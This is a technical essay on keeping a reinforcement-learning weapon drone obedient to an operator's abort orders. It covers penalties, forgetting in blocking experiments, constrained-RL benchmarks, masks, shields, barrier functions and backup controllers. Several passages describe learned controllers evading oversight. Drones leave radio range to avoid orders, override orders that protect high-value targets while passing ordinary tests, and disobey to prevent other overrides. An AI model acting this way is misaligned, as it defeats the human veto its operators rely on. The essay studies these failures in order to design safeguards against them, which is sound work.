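In a simulator, the designer can send abort orders as often as she likes, but sending them too often can teach the drone to avoid receiving them. If orders arrive in one real mission out of 1,000, staying in range and obeying earns 9.99 on average, and leaving range earns 9, so the drone does better by staying. If she sends orders in half of all simulated missions, staying earns only 5 on average, and the drone learns to leave.

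She can avoid this by adding episodes that begin with an abort order in force. The drone then practises breaking off, while the chance of receiving an order during an ordinary mission stays realistic.

### Forgetting the penalty

A system that has learned to avoid a penalty can still forget how to. Saunders and colleagues found this when they tested human intervention in three Atari games, where they defined one event in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without supervision, the learning system caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

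For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The system also received a penalty for each catastrophic action it chose. A neural network called the Blocker, trained on the researcher's decisions, then did the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours. In the comparison runs, the system kept receiving penalties after the human phase but nothing blocked its actions, so the experiment compares a penalty alone with a penalty plus blocking.

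The penalties in Pong and Road Runner exceeded the highest total return the system could achieve, by 46 and 15,000 points respectively, so no catastrophe could be worth its penalty. With blocking, the system caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it died once per 10,000 frames, compared with once per 200 without supervision. With the penalty alone, it caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised system, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. Blocking also led to faster learning and better scores.

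*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) gives the penalised system's total catastrophes only as graphs. In the short conference version, the scales run to 80 for Pong and 180,000 for Space Invaders. Clipping limited the Space Invaders penalty to 1, which may explain some of the difference, but a catastrophe is also a very different event in each game.

According to the conference version, the penalised system kept failing because, once it had learned to avoid a forbidden move, its recent experience contained no examples of that move. Training continued to adjust the same network for other purposes, and these adjustments could make the move likely again. The system then repeated the move, received the penalty and learned to avoid it again. After the system had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and three in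 ten.

To check this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the system attempted a forbidden move in Pong while the Blocker stopped it from carrying the move out. They tested it with learning on and off, and with two ways of choosing actions:

| How the policy chose its actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
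| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice was therefore not the main cause. The attempts became much rarer only when learning stopped, which supports forgetting as the explanation. The table also shows that a remedy from the theory of penalties, deploying only the most probable action in each state, does not always help. In Pong, it eliminated the remaining attempts once the policy was frozen, but while the policy was still learning, attempts were more frequent than with random choice.

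### The case for a well-chosen penalty

In these experiments, blocking worked better than a hand-picked penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a better choice of penalty would remove the need for a separate constraint. They point out that the constraint's cost function can be as hard to design as the reward, and that designers often set the limit so high that violations remain frequent.

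They call their sufficient penalty the Minmax penalty. Its formula uses the longest expected run and how much the policy's choices affect safety, which are both hard to measure because they depend on every possible policy. The training algorithm therefore estimates the penalty as the difference between the highest and lowest values that the system has predicted or received so far. If the values have ranged from −2 to 10, the penalty for an unsafe outcome is 12. If failures push the system's predictions below the previous minimum, the penalty grows.

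This would help the designer who gave a missile launcher a reward of 50 and left the penalty for an override at 11, because the penalty would rise as the system learned the launcher's value. But the estimate leaves out the effect of chance on safety, so in a noisy task it starts lower than the theorem requires. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on further failures to raise it.

The first test of the method used a small grid world where random moves replaced a quarter of the system's own and one square held lava. Larger penalties for entering the lava slowed learning, while small ones produced unsafe policies. The learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety well.

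The harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards, and any collision ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm and with two algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, both with a cost limit of zero. Over ten runs each, the robot with the learned penalty failed far less often than the other three, which learned fast, risky routes. It also earned less reward, partly because the reward favoured moving directly towards the goal.

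That result is a success for penalties, but it doesn't contradict the blocking experiments. Like the penalties, the constrained algorithms worked by adjusting the policy during training, and nothing stopped the robot from driving into a hazard. In the blocking experiments, Dalal et al. and Saunders et al. tested mechanisms that changed the action before it took effect.

The method did less well when episodes continued after a collision. It still led to fewer violations during training than the other methods, but the robot struggled to earn reward while avoiding the hazards. For the drone, a designer could meet the theorem's condition by ending each simulated mission at the first override.

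Changing the penalty during training can also reduce excessive caution. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds a running total of the constrained quantity to the state and subtracts a penalty from the reward once that total exceeds a limit. The algorithm starts with a large penalty and reduces it by 5% whenever recent episodes have all stayed within the limit, down to a set minimum. The paper reports that it beat leading constrained methods on reward, on keeping to the limit, or on both.

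Jiang and colleagues also prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost within the limit. This is consistent with the earlier counterexample, in which no penalty reliably produced the best policy at a small permitted risk. A policy can stay within the limit and still give up more reward than necessary.

A designer can also start with a low penalty and raise it, which may suit the drone better. At p = 20, the drone can learn to attack and to obey clear orders. The designer can then raise p to make it more careful with doubtful ones. The drone will override more orders along the way, which is acceptable only in simulation.

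### What simulation changes

Dalal and Saunders, with their colleagues, wanted systems that never violate a rule, even while learning. A designer who trains a drone in simulation doesn't need that, because a simulated override harms nobody. Much of the advantage they found for blocking was fewer violations during training, which matter less to her. The rarity of abort orders is also a smaller problem, since she can create as many as she needs. If a large penalty produces a drone that never attacks, she will notice before anyone deploys it.

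She can also manage forgetting by freezing the policy before deployment, but she cannot simply use the last version from training. In Pong, a version saved at the wrong moment would have given a forbidden move a probability of 0.3. She has to test the frozen version, and about 3,000 test orders with no overrides would show with 95% confidence that it overrides fewer than one order in 1,000. The test covers only conditions like those in the simulator.

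Real conditions may differ most from training where the operator is involved. Saunders and colleagues argue that training in simulation would need better ways to transfer what a system learns to the real world, and that for many tasks nobody can simulate people accurately. It is especially hard to predict how people will adapt to the system. A simulated operator might always send the abort order promptly and clearly, while a real one might hesitate, cancel an order and send it again, or wait for a second opinion. A drone that never encountered this behaviour in training may not respond to it as the designer intended.

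Penalties no longer apply once the policy is frozen. If a jammer garbles a message in a way that never occurred in training, whether the drone attacks depends on how its network generalises. If the drone keeps learning in the field, penalties can correct it, but only after it has overridden a real abort. It could then also start forgetting the rule again, and might have to override more aborts to relearn it.

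*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training robots in the real world in which a second learned policy decides when to interrupt the robot and how to correct it, while a human can still take over as an external safety backstop. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, which treats the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. This can teach a robot to avoid the mistakes that make people intervene. Applied to an abort order, RLIF would penalise the drone for receiving the order even if it obeyed, giving it another reason to leave radio range.

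## What makes a constraint hard?

Researchers use the word "constraint" both for a device that blocks an action and for a training algorithm that only makes the action less likely. The rules also differ in strength, and some allow a drone to override abort orders occasionally.

### Four strengths of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety rule into a learning problem. Three of them, plus a stricter variant, cover the main options for an abort order. Let cₜ be 1 if the drone commits an override at step t, and 0 otherwise.

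An expected-cost limit caps the average number of overrides, with later ones discounted:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

A violation-probability limit caps the chance that a mission contains any override at all:

P(cₜ = 1 for some t) ≤ δ

A probability-one rule reduces that chance to zero:

P(cₜ = 0 for all t) = 1

A forbidden-action rule applies to each decision separately. If F(s) is the set of actions forbidden in state s, the policy π has to satisfy

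π(a | s) = 0 for every state s and every action a in F(s)

For the drone, F(s) contains the release command whenever an abort is in force.

Suppose every mission contains one abort order, γ = 1, and the designer sets an expected-cost limit of 0.01 per mission. A policy that overrides one order in a hundred has an expected cost of exactly 0.01, so it satisfies the constraint. If only 30% of missions contain an order, the same limit allows the drone to override one order in 30.

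Under such a limit, the best policy overrides the abort orders that protect the most valuable targets. Suppose that 1% of abort orders protect a missile launcher worth 50, and the rest protect targets worth 10. Overriding every launcher order uses up the 1% allowance and earns an average of 0.5 per abort order, against about 0.1 for overriding orders at random. The optimal drone therefore overrides every order that protects a launcher and obeys the rest, so an operator who tested the veto only on ordinary targets would find nothing wrong with it.

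Wachi and colleagues show that the expected number of violations is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Without discounting, limiting the expected number of overrides to 0.01 therefore also keeps the chance of any override at or below 1%. But a 1% limit on that chance can still allow more than 0.01 expected overrides. For example, a sentry gun that malfunctions on one day in 1,000 and then overrides 50 orders has a 0.1% chance of overriding any order on a given day, but averages 0.05 overrides a day.

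Discounting weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, an override at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the cost, so a limit of 0.01 allows such an override in about 7.5% of missions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for missions of fixed length, this kind of error shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ. Tightening the limit can remove the error but also rules out some policies that would have met the probability target.

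Training directly on the probability may avoid some of that waste. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared an algorithm that does this with one that limits cumulative cost. On two simulated navigation tasks, the first achieved higher return and safety. The algorithms also differed in other ways, so the type of constraint may not explain the whole gap.

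The probability-one rule and the forbidden-action rule are both hard, since neither permits a violation for any amount of reward. They differ in states the policy never reaches. If the drone always leaves radio range before an order can arrive, it satisfies the probability-one rule even if it would ignore any order it did receive. The forbidden-action rule would still block the release command if an order did arrive, for instance because the drone's radio range is longer than the designer assumed.

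A forbidden-action rule is simplest when the forbidden event is itself an action, such as a release command. If the event is a state, such as a bomb hitting a street, the designer has to work out which earlier actions lead to it. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) notes that earlier studies of rules that must hold at every step assumed either that only actions could be unsafe or that transitions were deterministic.

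### A penalty that training adjusts

The solution of a constrained Markov decision process is the policy with the highest expected return, J_r, among those whose expected cost, J_c, is at most a limit d. Engineers usually look for it with a Lagrangian method, which combines the two quantities into one score:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ itself, with a step size η:

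λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, as *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) explains for its version of the method. The multiplier works like the penalty p, except that the algorithm sets its size.

The drone example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each override earns a reward of 10, d is 0.01 overrides per abort order, and λ starts at 0 with η = 1. While λ is below 10, the best policy overrides every order, so λ rises by 0.99 per round and reaches 10.89 after 11 rounds. The best policy then obeys every order, and λ falls by 0.01 per round until it drops below 10. The drone then overrides every order again for one round, which pushes λ back above 10.

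From then on, the drone ignores all orders in one round out of every 100. The average over training meets the limit exactly, but each version of the policy either always obeys or never does. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, so the swings are smaller but don't disappear. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag, in which the policy behaves unsafely while the multiplier is still small and too cautiously once it has grown large.

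Setting the limit d to zero does not make the constraint hard. The multiplier λ can then never fall, but it rises only when a batch of training data contains a violation. If overrides are rare, most batches contain no overrides, so λ does not change.

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up using constraints alone, with no reward. One constraint required the probability of falling over to be zero. Their problem has the same mathematical form as one with an ordinary weighted reward, except that the algorithm tunes the weights, which makes the connection between constraints and penalties explicit. The method worked in simulation, where five hand-written reward functions had failed, and the policy then worked on the real robot. But zero probability was a training target, and nothing would have caught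 the robot if it had started to fall.

Much "constrained" learning is soft in this sense, and the multiplier, like any penalty, is used only during training. Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee during or after training for several of the best-known algorithms based on expected cost. They list guarantees both during and after training for Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, which changes the action itself.

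### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that constraints should become the standard way to express safety in this field. Their main reason was that a designer can more easily say how many accidents she will accept than guess the penalty that produces that number. To measure progress, they built a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym, which OpenAI announced in November 2019 (*Safety Gym*).

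The benchmark has 18 tasks with safety limits. In each task, one of three robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so a policy can't memorise a safe route. The benchmark counts the steps in which the robot makes an unsafe contact.

Ray and colleagues compared Lagrangian versions of two common training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update and tries to keep each new policy within the limit. The scores below average three training runs per task and set PPO without any constraint at 1:

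| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also most of the excess cost, which surprised Ray and colleagues because it was designed to keep cost within the limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the approximations CPO makes at each update, which can produce a policy that exceeds the limit and then has to recover. Even in theory, CPO's guarantee allows the cost to exceed the limit by an amount that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

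Later results were more mixed. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark, found Lagrangian methods dependable but limited. Second-order methods, which include CPO, did better on its navigation tasks and worse on tasks with a speed limit.

### Results in 2026

Belouadah and colleagues designed their algorithm, CSPO, to reduce the lag in the multiplier. The strength of its squared penalty depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy. A steep response gets a gentler correction, so that the policy doesn't overshoot. They compared it with 11 other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. These are the results for the four navigation tasks, with the return first and the cost in brackets:

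| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) |
| Car, goal | 27.11 (24.0) | 27.70 (26.8) | 26.67 (27.4) |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.15 (24.4) | 9.05 (24.1) | 7.02 (25.0) |
| Point robot, goal | 23.79 (23.7) | 21.78 (22.0) | 22.58 (26.9) |

CSPO's average cost was below 25 on all nine tasks, and on these four it had the highest return of any algorithm that met the limit. On a task with a running robot called HalfCheetah, however, at least three other algorithms stayed within the limit and had returns over a third higher than CSPO's.

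The lag became shorter but did not disappear. On three of the walking and running tasks, CSPO took about two to seven rounds of training to get back under the limit after exceeding it.

These are good results for the problem the field has set itself, but solving that problem falls far short of providing an inviolable veto. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and a system that averages 24 can still have much worse individual episodes. Better methods for meeting an average limit are therefore not enough for a designer who wants the drone to obey every abort order.

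The cost function also has to count the right events. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost, which a designer can specify just as badly. They answer that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they do rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over from one task to another. That answer is fair for collisions but helps less with an abort order, because a cost that counts overrides is zero for a drone that has left radio range.

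### Side constraints

A rule against overrides can mean that the drone must not commit one, or that it should keep their total number as low as possible. Robert Nozick drew this distinction for moral rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who treats respect for rights as a goal will violate one right to prevent several worse violations. A side constraint rules this out because it limits what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations. In Nozick's example, a mob will rampage unless somebody punishes an innocent man. Punishing him might reduce the total number of rights violations, but a side constraint forbids it.

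Suppose the drone's target is an enemy transmitter that forges cancellations of abort orders. The operator sees a bus and orders the drone to stop. If the drone obeys, the transmitter survives, and three other drones will later accept forged cancellations of their own abort orders and attack. By disobeying this order, the drone would prevent those three orders from being overridden.

If the reward subtracts p for every override in the fleet, attacking gives the drone 10 − p and obeying gives it −3p. Attacking scores 10 + 2p higher, so a larger penalty increases the drone's incentive to ignore the operator. An expected-cost limit of two overrides is worse, because it rules out obeying and permits the attack. No policy can satisfy a probability-one rule that covers the whole fleet. A lexicographic objective, which ranks fewer overrides above any amount of reward, also favours the attack.

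Only the forbidden-action rule makes the drone obey. It has the form of a side constraint because it checks the current command against the current state, regardless of what other drones will do.

The designer could instead penalise each drone only for its own overrides, and the penalised drone would then obey too. But it could still commit one override to prevent several of its own later. If a fault was going to make a drone ignore its next three orders, it could prevent those overrides by disobeying one order now and dropping its remaining bombs. A forbidden-action rule that worked would also block the three later overrides, so the drone would not need to disobey an order now to prevent them.

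Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a method whose guarantee is a goal in Nozick's sense. If the norms do not conflict, a system that learns optimal behaviour will minimise violations over time. That is a reasonable aim for many social rules, but it does not by itself rule out committing one violation to prevent several.

The drawback of the side constraint is that three streets are hit in the example instead of one. One reason to accept this is that the operator can withdraw her order if somebody tells her about the transmitter, so obeying leaves the decision to her. Another is that the alternative relies on the drone's forecast. If the drone assigns probability q to the three later overrides, attacking lowers the expected total whenever q is above one third, so the drone would ignore her even on a prediction it considered more likely false than true. Nozick left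 open whether side constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

### Rules about the signal and rules about the fact

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different objection to absolute rules in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and he may or may not intend to kill them. If a rule against killing the innocent forbids any act with some chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids far too much. If the rule instead permits a shot when that chance is below a threshold, it can contradict itself when there are two such skiers. The chance may be just below the threshold for each shot but above it for the two together, so the rule allows each shot but forbids the pair.

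Both problems apply to the rule "never attack when the operator wants the attack stopped". When the imperfect decoder described earlier reports nothing, there is still a 0.43% chance that an abort is in force. If no chance is acceptable, the drone never attacks, as under an infinite penalty. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly above everything else and therefore never leaves the garage. They relax the ranking so that a large gain on a lower priority can outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

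A threshold of 0.5% allows the drone to make each attack, but two attacks carry a combined risk of 0.86%. The designer therefore has to decide whether the threshold applies to an attack, a mission or a whole campaign. With a violation-probability limit, she makes the same decision when she sets the length of an episode.

A rule tied to the received signal avoids the paralysis. The rule is "never release while the software holds a valid abort order", and the software can check this condition with certainty. When the decoder reports no abort order, the drone may attack, and it doesn't break the rule however many times it does so.

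The drawback is that the rule no longer covers everything the operator wants. The drone still attacks against her wishes in three of every thousand missions, even though the log records full compliance. The uncertainty that worried Jackson and Smith is now in the design of the decoder, because an engineer has to decide what counts as an order.

She can make the rule more cautious by having it also stop the drone when a message is unreadable. Suppose this cuts missed orders from one in 100 to one in 1,000, but noise then stops the drone in 5% of missions with no order. Per thousand missions, unwanted attacks fall from 3 to 0.3, but the drone abandons 35 attacks that the operator would have allowed. An enemy can also stop the drone more easily with noise.

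Designers can combine a signal rule with a penalty. The rule handles orders that the software has clearly received, and a penalty based on what the operator actually sent teaches the policy to be careful when reception is unclear. Neither removes the reward the policy can gain by leaving radio range.

### Duties after a violation

A drone may eventually break even a well-enforced rule, for example if a faulty rack drops a bomb after an abort order. The operator would then want the drone to steer the bomb into empty ground, leave the fuze unarmed, hold its other weapons and report what happened, but the rule "never override an abort order" doesn't require any of these actions.

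A probability-one rule gives no guidance at this point, because it has already been broken whether the drone steers the bomb away from the bus or towards it. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that applies only after another duty has been broken. Robohub gives the example of a car that should keep ten metres from the vehicles around it. If the car behind comes closer, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front. The article adds that many basic methods for safe reinforcement learning have trouble with such duties.

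Neufeld and colleagues handle them by giving each duty its own penalty and adding a record of past violations to the state. They tested the method in the game Pac-Man, where the player normally earns 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. One rule forbade eating ghosts, and a conflicting rule of higher priority required eating one early in the game. A third rule required the player to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

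With no rules, a system trained with PPO ate about 3.6 ghosts per game and almost never stopped after eating one. With all three rules, it ate about 1.1 per game and failed to stop after roughly one ghost in 340. These figures are averages over 20 trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games. The system learned to stop after a violation through penalties, so the duty to stop was no harder a constraint than any other penalised rule.

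Whether the designer rewards compliance or penalises violations also matters. According to Robohub, rewarding a system whenever it complies can teach it to stall, because it also complies when the rule does not apply. A drone rewarded this way might circle until its fuel ran out, since it would earn points for not overriding orders even when nobody had sent any, whereas penalising violations would not give it this incentive.

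A forbidden-action rule can include duties after a violation if the designer specifies the forbidden actions F(s) for states that should never occur. With a bomb in the air and an abort in force, F(s) would contain arming the fuze and steering towards the target. At least one action must remain available in every such state. The policy also needs training in these states, but a drone that follows the rule won't reach them unless some training episodes begin with the bomb already falling.

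If the designer also uses penalties, she should apply the full penalty for the original override even when the drone diverts the bomb. If diverting it cancelled the penalty, the drone could gain by releasing the bomb despite an abort order, in case the operator changed her mind while it fell.

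## How is a hard constraint built into a learned controller?

A forbidden-action rule works only if some mechanism applies it every time the drone makes a decision. The simplest mechanism, the action mask, covers only the current decision. Others also account for where a command will lead, which matters because a drone can lose the ability to obey an abort order before the order arrives.

### Action masks

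Suppose an abort is in force and the drone's policy gives attacking a probability of 0.6, holding position 0.2, turning back 0.15 and climbing 0.05. The mask sets the probability of attacking to zero, so the software cannot select it even though it was the policy's most likely choice. The mask then divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so that they add up to 1 again. The drone now holds with probability 0.5, turns back with 0.375 and climbs with 0.125.

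In practice, the mask acts before the probabilities are computed. The neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number such as −100 million. The resulting probability is so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

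The mask also affects what the policy learns. Training adjusts scores according to how they affected the return, and a masked action's score had no effect. Huang and Ontañón calculate the adjustment for an example with four equally likely actions, one masked, after the policy picks a permitted action. The chosen action's score goes up by 0.67, the other two permitted scores go down by 0.33 each, and the masked score does not change. A drone that always trained with the mask would therefore never learn that it should not attack during an abort.

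Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simple strategy game where the policy directed workers to harvest resources and the mask kept the policy from selecting units it could not use. With the mask, the policies scored 40 on all four map sizes. When they removed the mask after training, the average score fell to between 17 and 34. Without it, the policies tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps on the largest map.

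They also trained policies with penalties for invalid actions instead of a mask. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, but a penalty of 1 produced a score of zero. On the three larger maps, no penalty produced an average score above 1. This is an extreme case of the exploration problem, because only about two of the 576 possible units on the largest map were valid choices. An abort order rules out far fewer of a drone's actions, so a mask would probably have a smaller advantage over a penalty.

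The designer has to list every action that could carry out the attack. Masking the release command is not enough if the drone can also guide another aircraft's bomb with a laser or fly into the target. In the strategy game, the mask covered two of the eight parts of each action, and the policies could still make invalid choices in the other six.

### Shields

Listing forbidden actions by hand is difficult when an action causes trouble only several steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe how software can compute the list from a written rule. They call the resulting component a shield.

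For the drone, suppose that a zone surrounds the target and that the rule requires the drone to be out of the zone within three steps of an abort order. The drone moves one cell per step, and the number of each cell is the number of steps needed to leave the zone from there. The designer would build the shield as follows:

1. She writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that has operators such as "always" and "at the next step".
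2. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Here the states record whether an order has arrived and how many steps have passed since then. One extra state means that the drone has broken the rule.
3. She supplies a simplified model of the drone and its surroundings that allows for everything that could happen. In this case, the drone moves at most one cell per step, and an order can arrive at any time.
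4. Software combines the automaton and the model into a safety game. On each turn the environment moves, for instance by sending an abort order, and the drone responds. The drone wins if it never breaks the rule.
5. The software works backwards from the broken-rule state to find the winning region, the states from which the drone can win whatever the environment does.

The shield then blocks every action that could take the drone out of the winning region. If an order arrives, the drone can still leave in time from cell 3 but not from cell 4, so the shield stops a drone in cell 3 from going deeper even though nobody has sent an order.

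Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres could flow in before the valve can close. The game solved to build this shield has 602 states, most of them winning.

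A shield built this way provably enforces the rule and blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the model. The proof assumes that the model is right. If the tank fills faster than the model allows, the shield wins the game by definition, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

### The point of no return

A mask or shield can easily prevent a bomb's release. Stopping an attack is harder when the vehicle is itself the weapon, because momentum keeps it moving after the abort order.

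Take a vehicle closing on its target at 200 m/s that can brake at no more than 10 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 200²/(2 × 10) = 2,000 m

Suppose the designer blocks only the attack itself once the abort order arrives. The order comes when the vehicle is 1,500 m from the target. The vehicle immediately brakes as hard as it can but still hits the target at 100 m/s. No override would appear in the log, because the vehicle did everything it could after receiving the order.

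To keep the abort possible, a filter has to start braking at 2,000 m, even though no order has come. It also has to allow for the delay before an order takes effect. If the delay is two seconds, the vehicle covers another 400 m.

| Closing speed | Stopping distance | With a two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 125 m | 225 m |
| 100 m/s | 500 m | 700 m |
| 200 m/s | 2,000 m | 2,400 m |
| 300 m/s | 4,500 m | 5,100 m |

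*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, distinguishes two sets of states for this reason. The constraint set contains every state in which the system has not yet broken the rule. The safe set contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system from ever breaking it. The largest possible safe set is called the viability kernel. At 1,500 m, the vehicle is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set.

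A filter that kept the abort possible all the way to the target would also prevent the attack, because the vehicle would slow as it approached and stop at the target. Likewise, a shield that required the system to obey abort orders sent while an unrecallable bomb was falling would block every release.

The designer therefore has to decide where the constraint ends. She could let the vehicle cross the 2,000 m line if no abort order has taken effect by then. The line would then be the point of no return, ten seconds before impact at constant speed, and the operator's last chance to send an abort order would come two seconds before that. Or she could keep the vehicle outside the line until the operator approves the final run, so that consent replaces the veto at the point where the veto stops working.

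The line's location also depends on how the vehicle aborts. A vehicle that swerves instead of braking, with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², can miss the target by 100 m if it starts turning about 900 m away. That gives the operator more than five extra seconds, provided the vehicle has somewhere empty to go.

### Control barrier functions

A mask suits a choice from a short list, such as whether to release. Braking and steering commands can take any value in a range, so they need a different mechanism, such as a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of its safe set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach for use in cars.

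The barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the vehicle, with x as the distance to the target and v as the closing speed, a suitable function is

h = 20x − v²

This is the formula that Hobbs and colleagues use for a car approaching a wall, rescaled for braking at 10 m/s². At 200 m/s, h is zero at 2,000 m and positive farther out. The barrier function h has to include speed so that the current command affects it immediately. Braking changes speed first and distance only later, so distance alone would not work.

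The filter does not let h fall too quickly. It requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number the designer chooses. For h to count as a control barrier function, at least one command within the system's physical limits must satisfy this condition in every safe state, and stricter definitions require it in unsafe states as well. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the condition says that h may not fall any further. Away from the edge, h can fall, but only in proportion to its size, so it never drops below h(0)e^(−αt).

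A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property called forward invariance. It holds whatever command the learned policy outputs, as long as the filter can always find a permitted command and the vehicle moves as the equations predict.

When the policy proposes a command, the filter looks for the nearest one that meets the condition:

minimise (u − u_policy)² over the available commands u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

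This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. For the vehicle, let u be its acceleration towards the target, between −10 and 10 m/s². Then dh/dt is −20v − 2vu, and the condition becomes

u ≤ αh/(2v) − 10

The next table gives the highest acceleration the filter allows at a closing speed of 200 m/s, with negative numbers meaning that the vehicle has to brake:

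| Distance to target | α = 0.1 per second | α = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 0 | no extra limit |
| 3,000 m | −5 | no extra limit |
| 2,200 m | −9 | 0 |
| 2,100 m | −9.5 | −5 |
| 2,000 m | −10 | −10 |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 5 m/s² at 3,000 m, the filter with α = 0.1 replaces it with braking at 5 m/s², but the filter with α = 1 leaves it unchanged. A small α makes the vehicle brake early and gently, while a large α delays braking until it has to be abrupt. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes this adjustability as an advantage over filters that typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

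For a weapon under a veto, a large α interferes less with attacks the operator wants, but it leaves less room for errors in the measured speed or distance. In this example, full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, but with several constraints a quadratic program may have no solution, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

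### Switching to a backup controller

Run-time assurance can also replace the policy's command altogether. In the version called Simplex, a monitor predicts the state that the policy's next command would produce. If that state is safe, the command goes through. If not, a simpler, checked backup controller takes over. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

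- u_actual = u_policy, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
- u_actual = u_backup, otherwise

Suppose the monitor checks the vehicle ten times a second and the backup controller brakes at full strength. At 2,015 m and 200 m/s, the policy's command is to hold speed. Doing so would put the vehicle at 1,995 m by the next check, too close to stop, so the monitor switches to the backup controller. The vehicle then comes to rest with 15 m to spare.

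The monitor can work without a formula for the safe set by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and checking that it stays within the rules and ends somewhere safe. A helicopter-type drone might end in a hover, while a fixed-wing drone would need to end in a circle it could keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation is often the only practical method for complicated vehicles, whose safe sets are hard to calculate in advance. They add that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors.

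The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the state is safe again, while a latched switch keeps the backup controller active until a further condition is met, such as a human decision. The switch has to be latched after an abort order. Otherwise the backup controller would turn the drone away, the monitor would detect a safe distance and return control, and the policy would resume the attack with the order still in force. If the monitor intervenes only to keep an abort possible, before any order has arrived, it can return control sooner.

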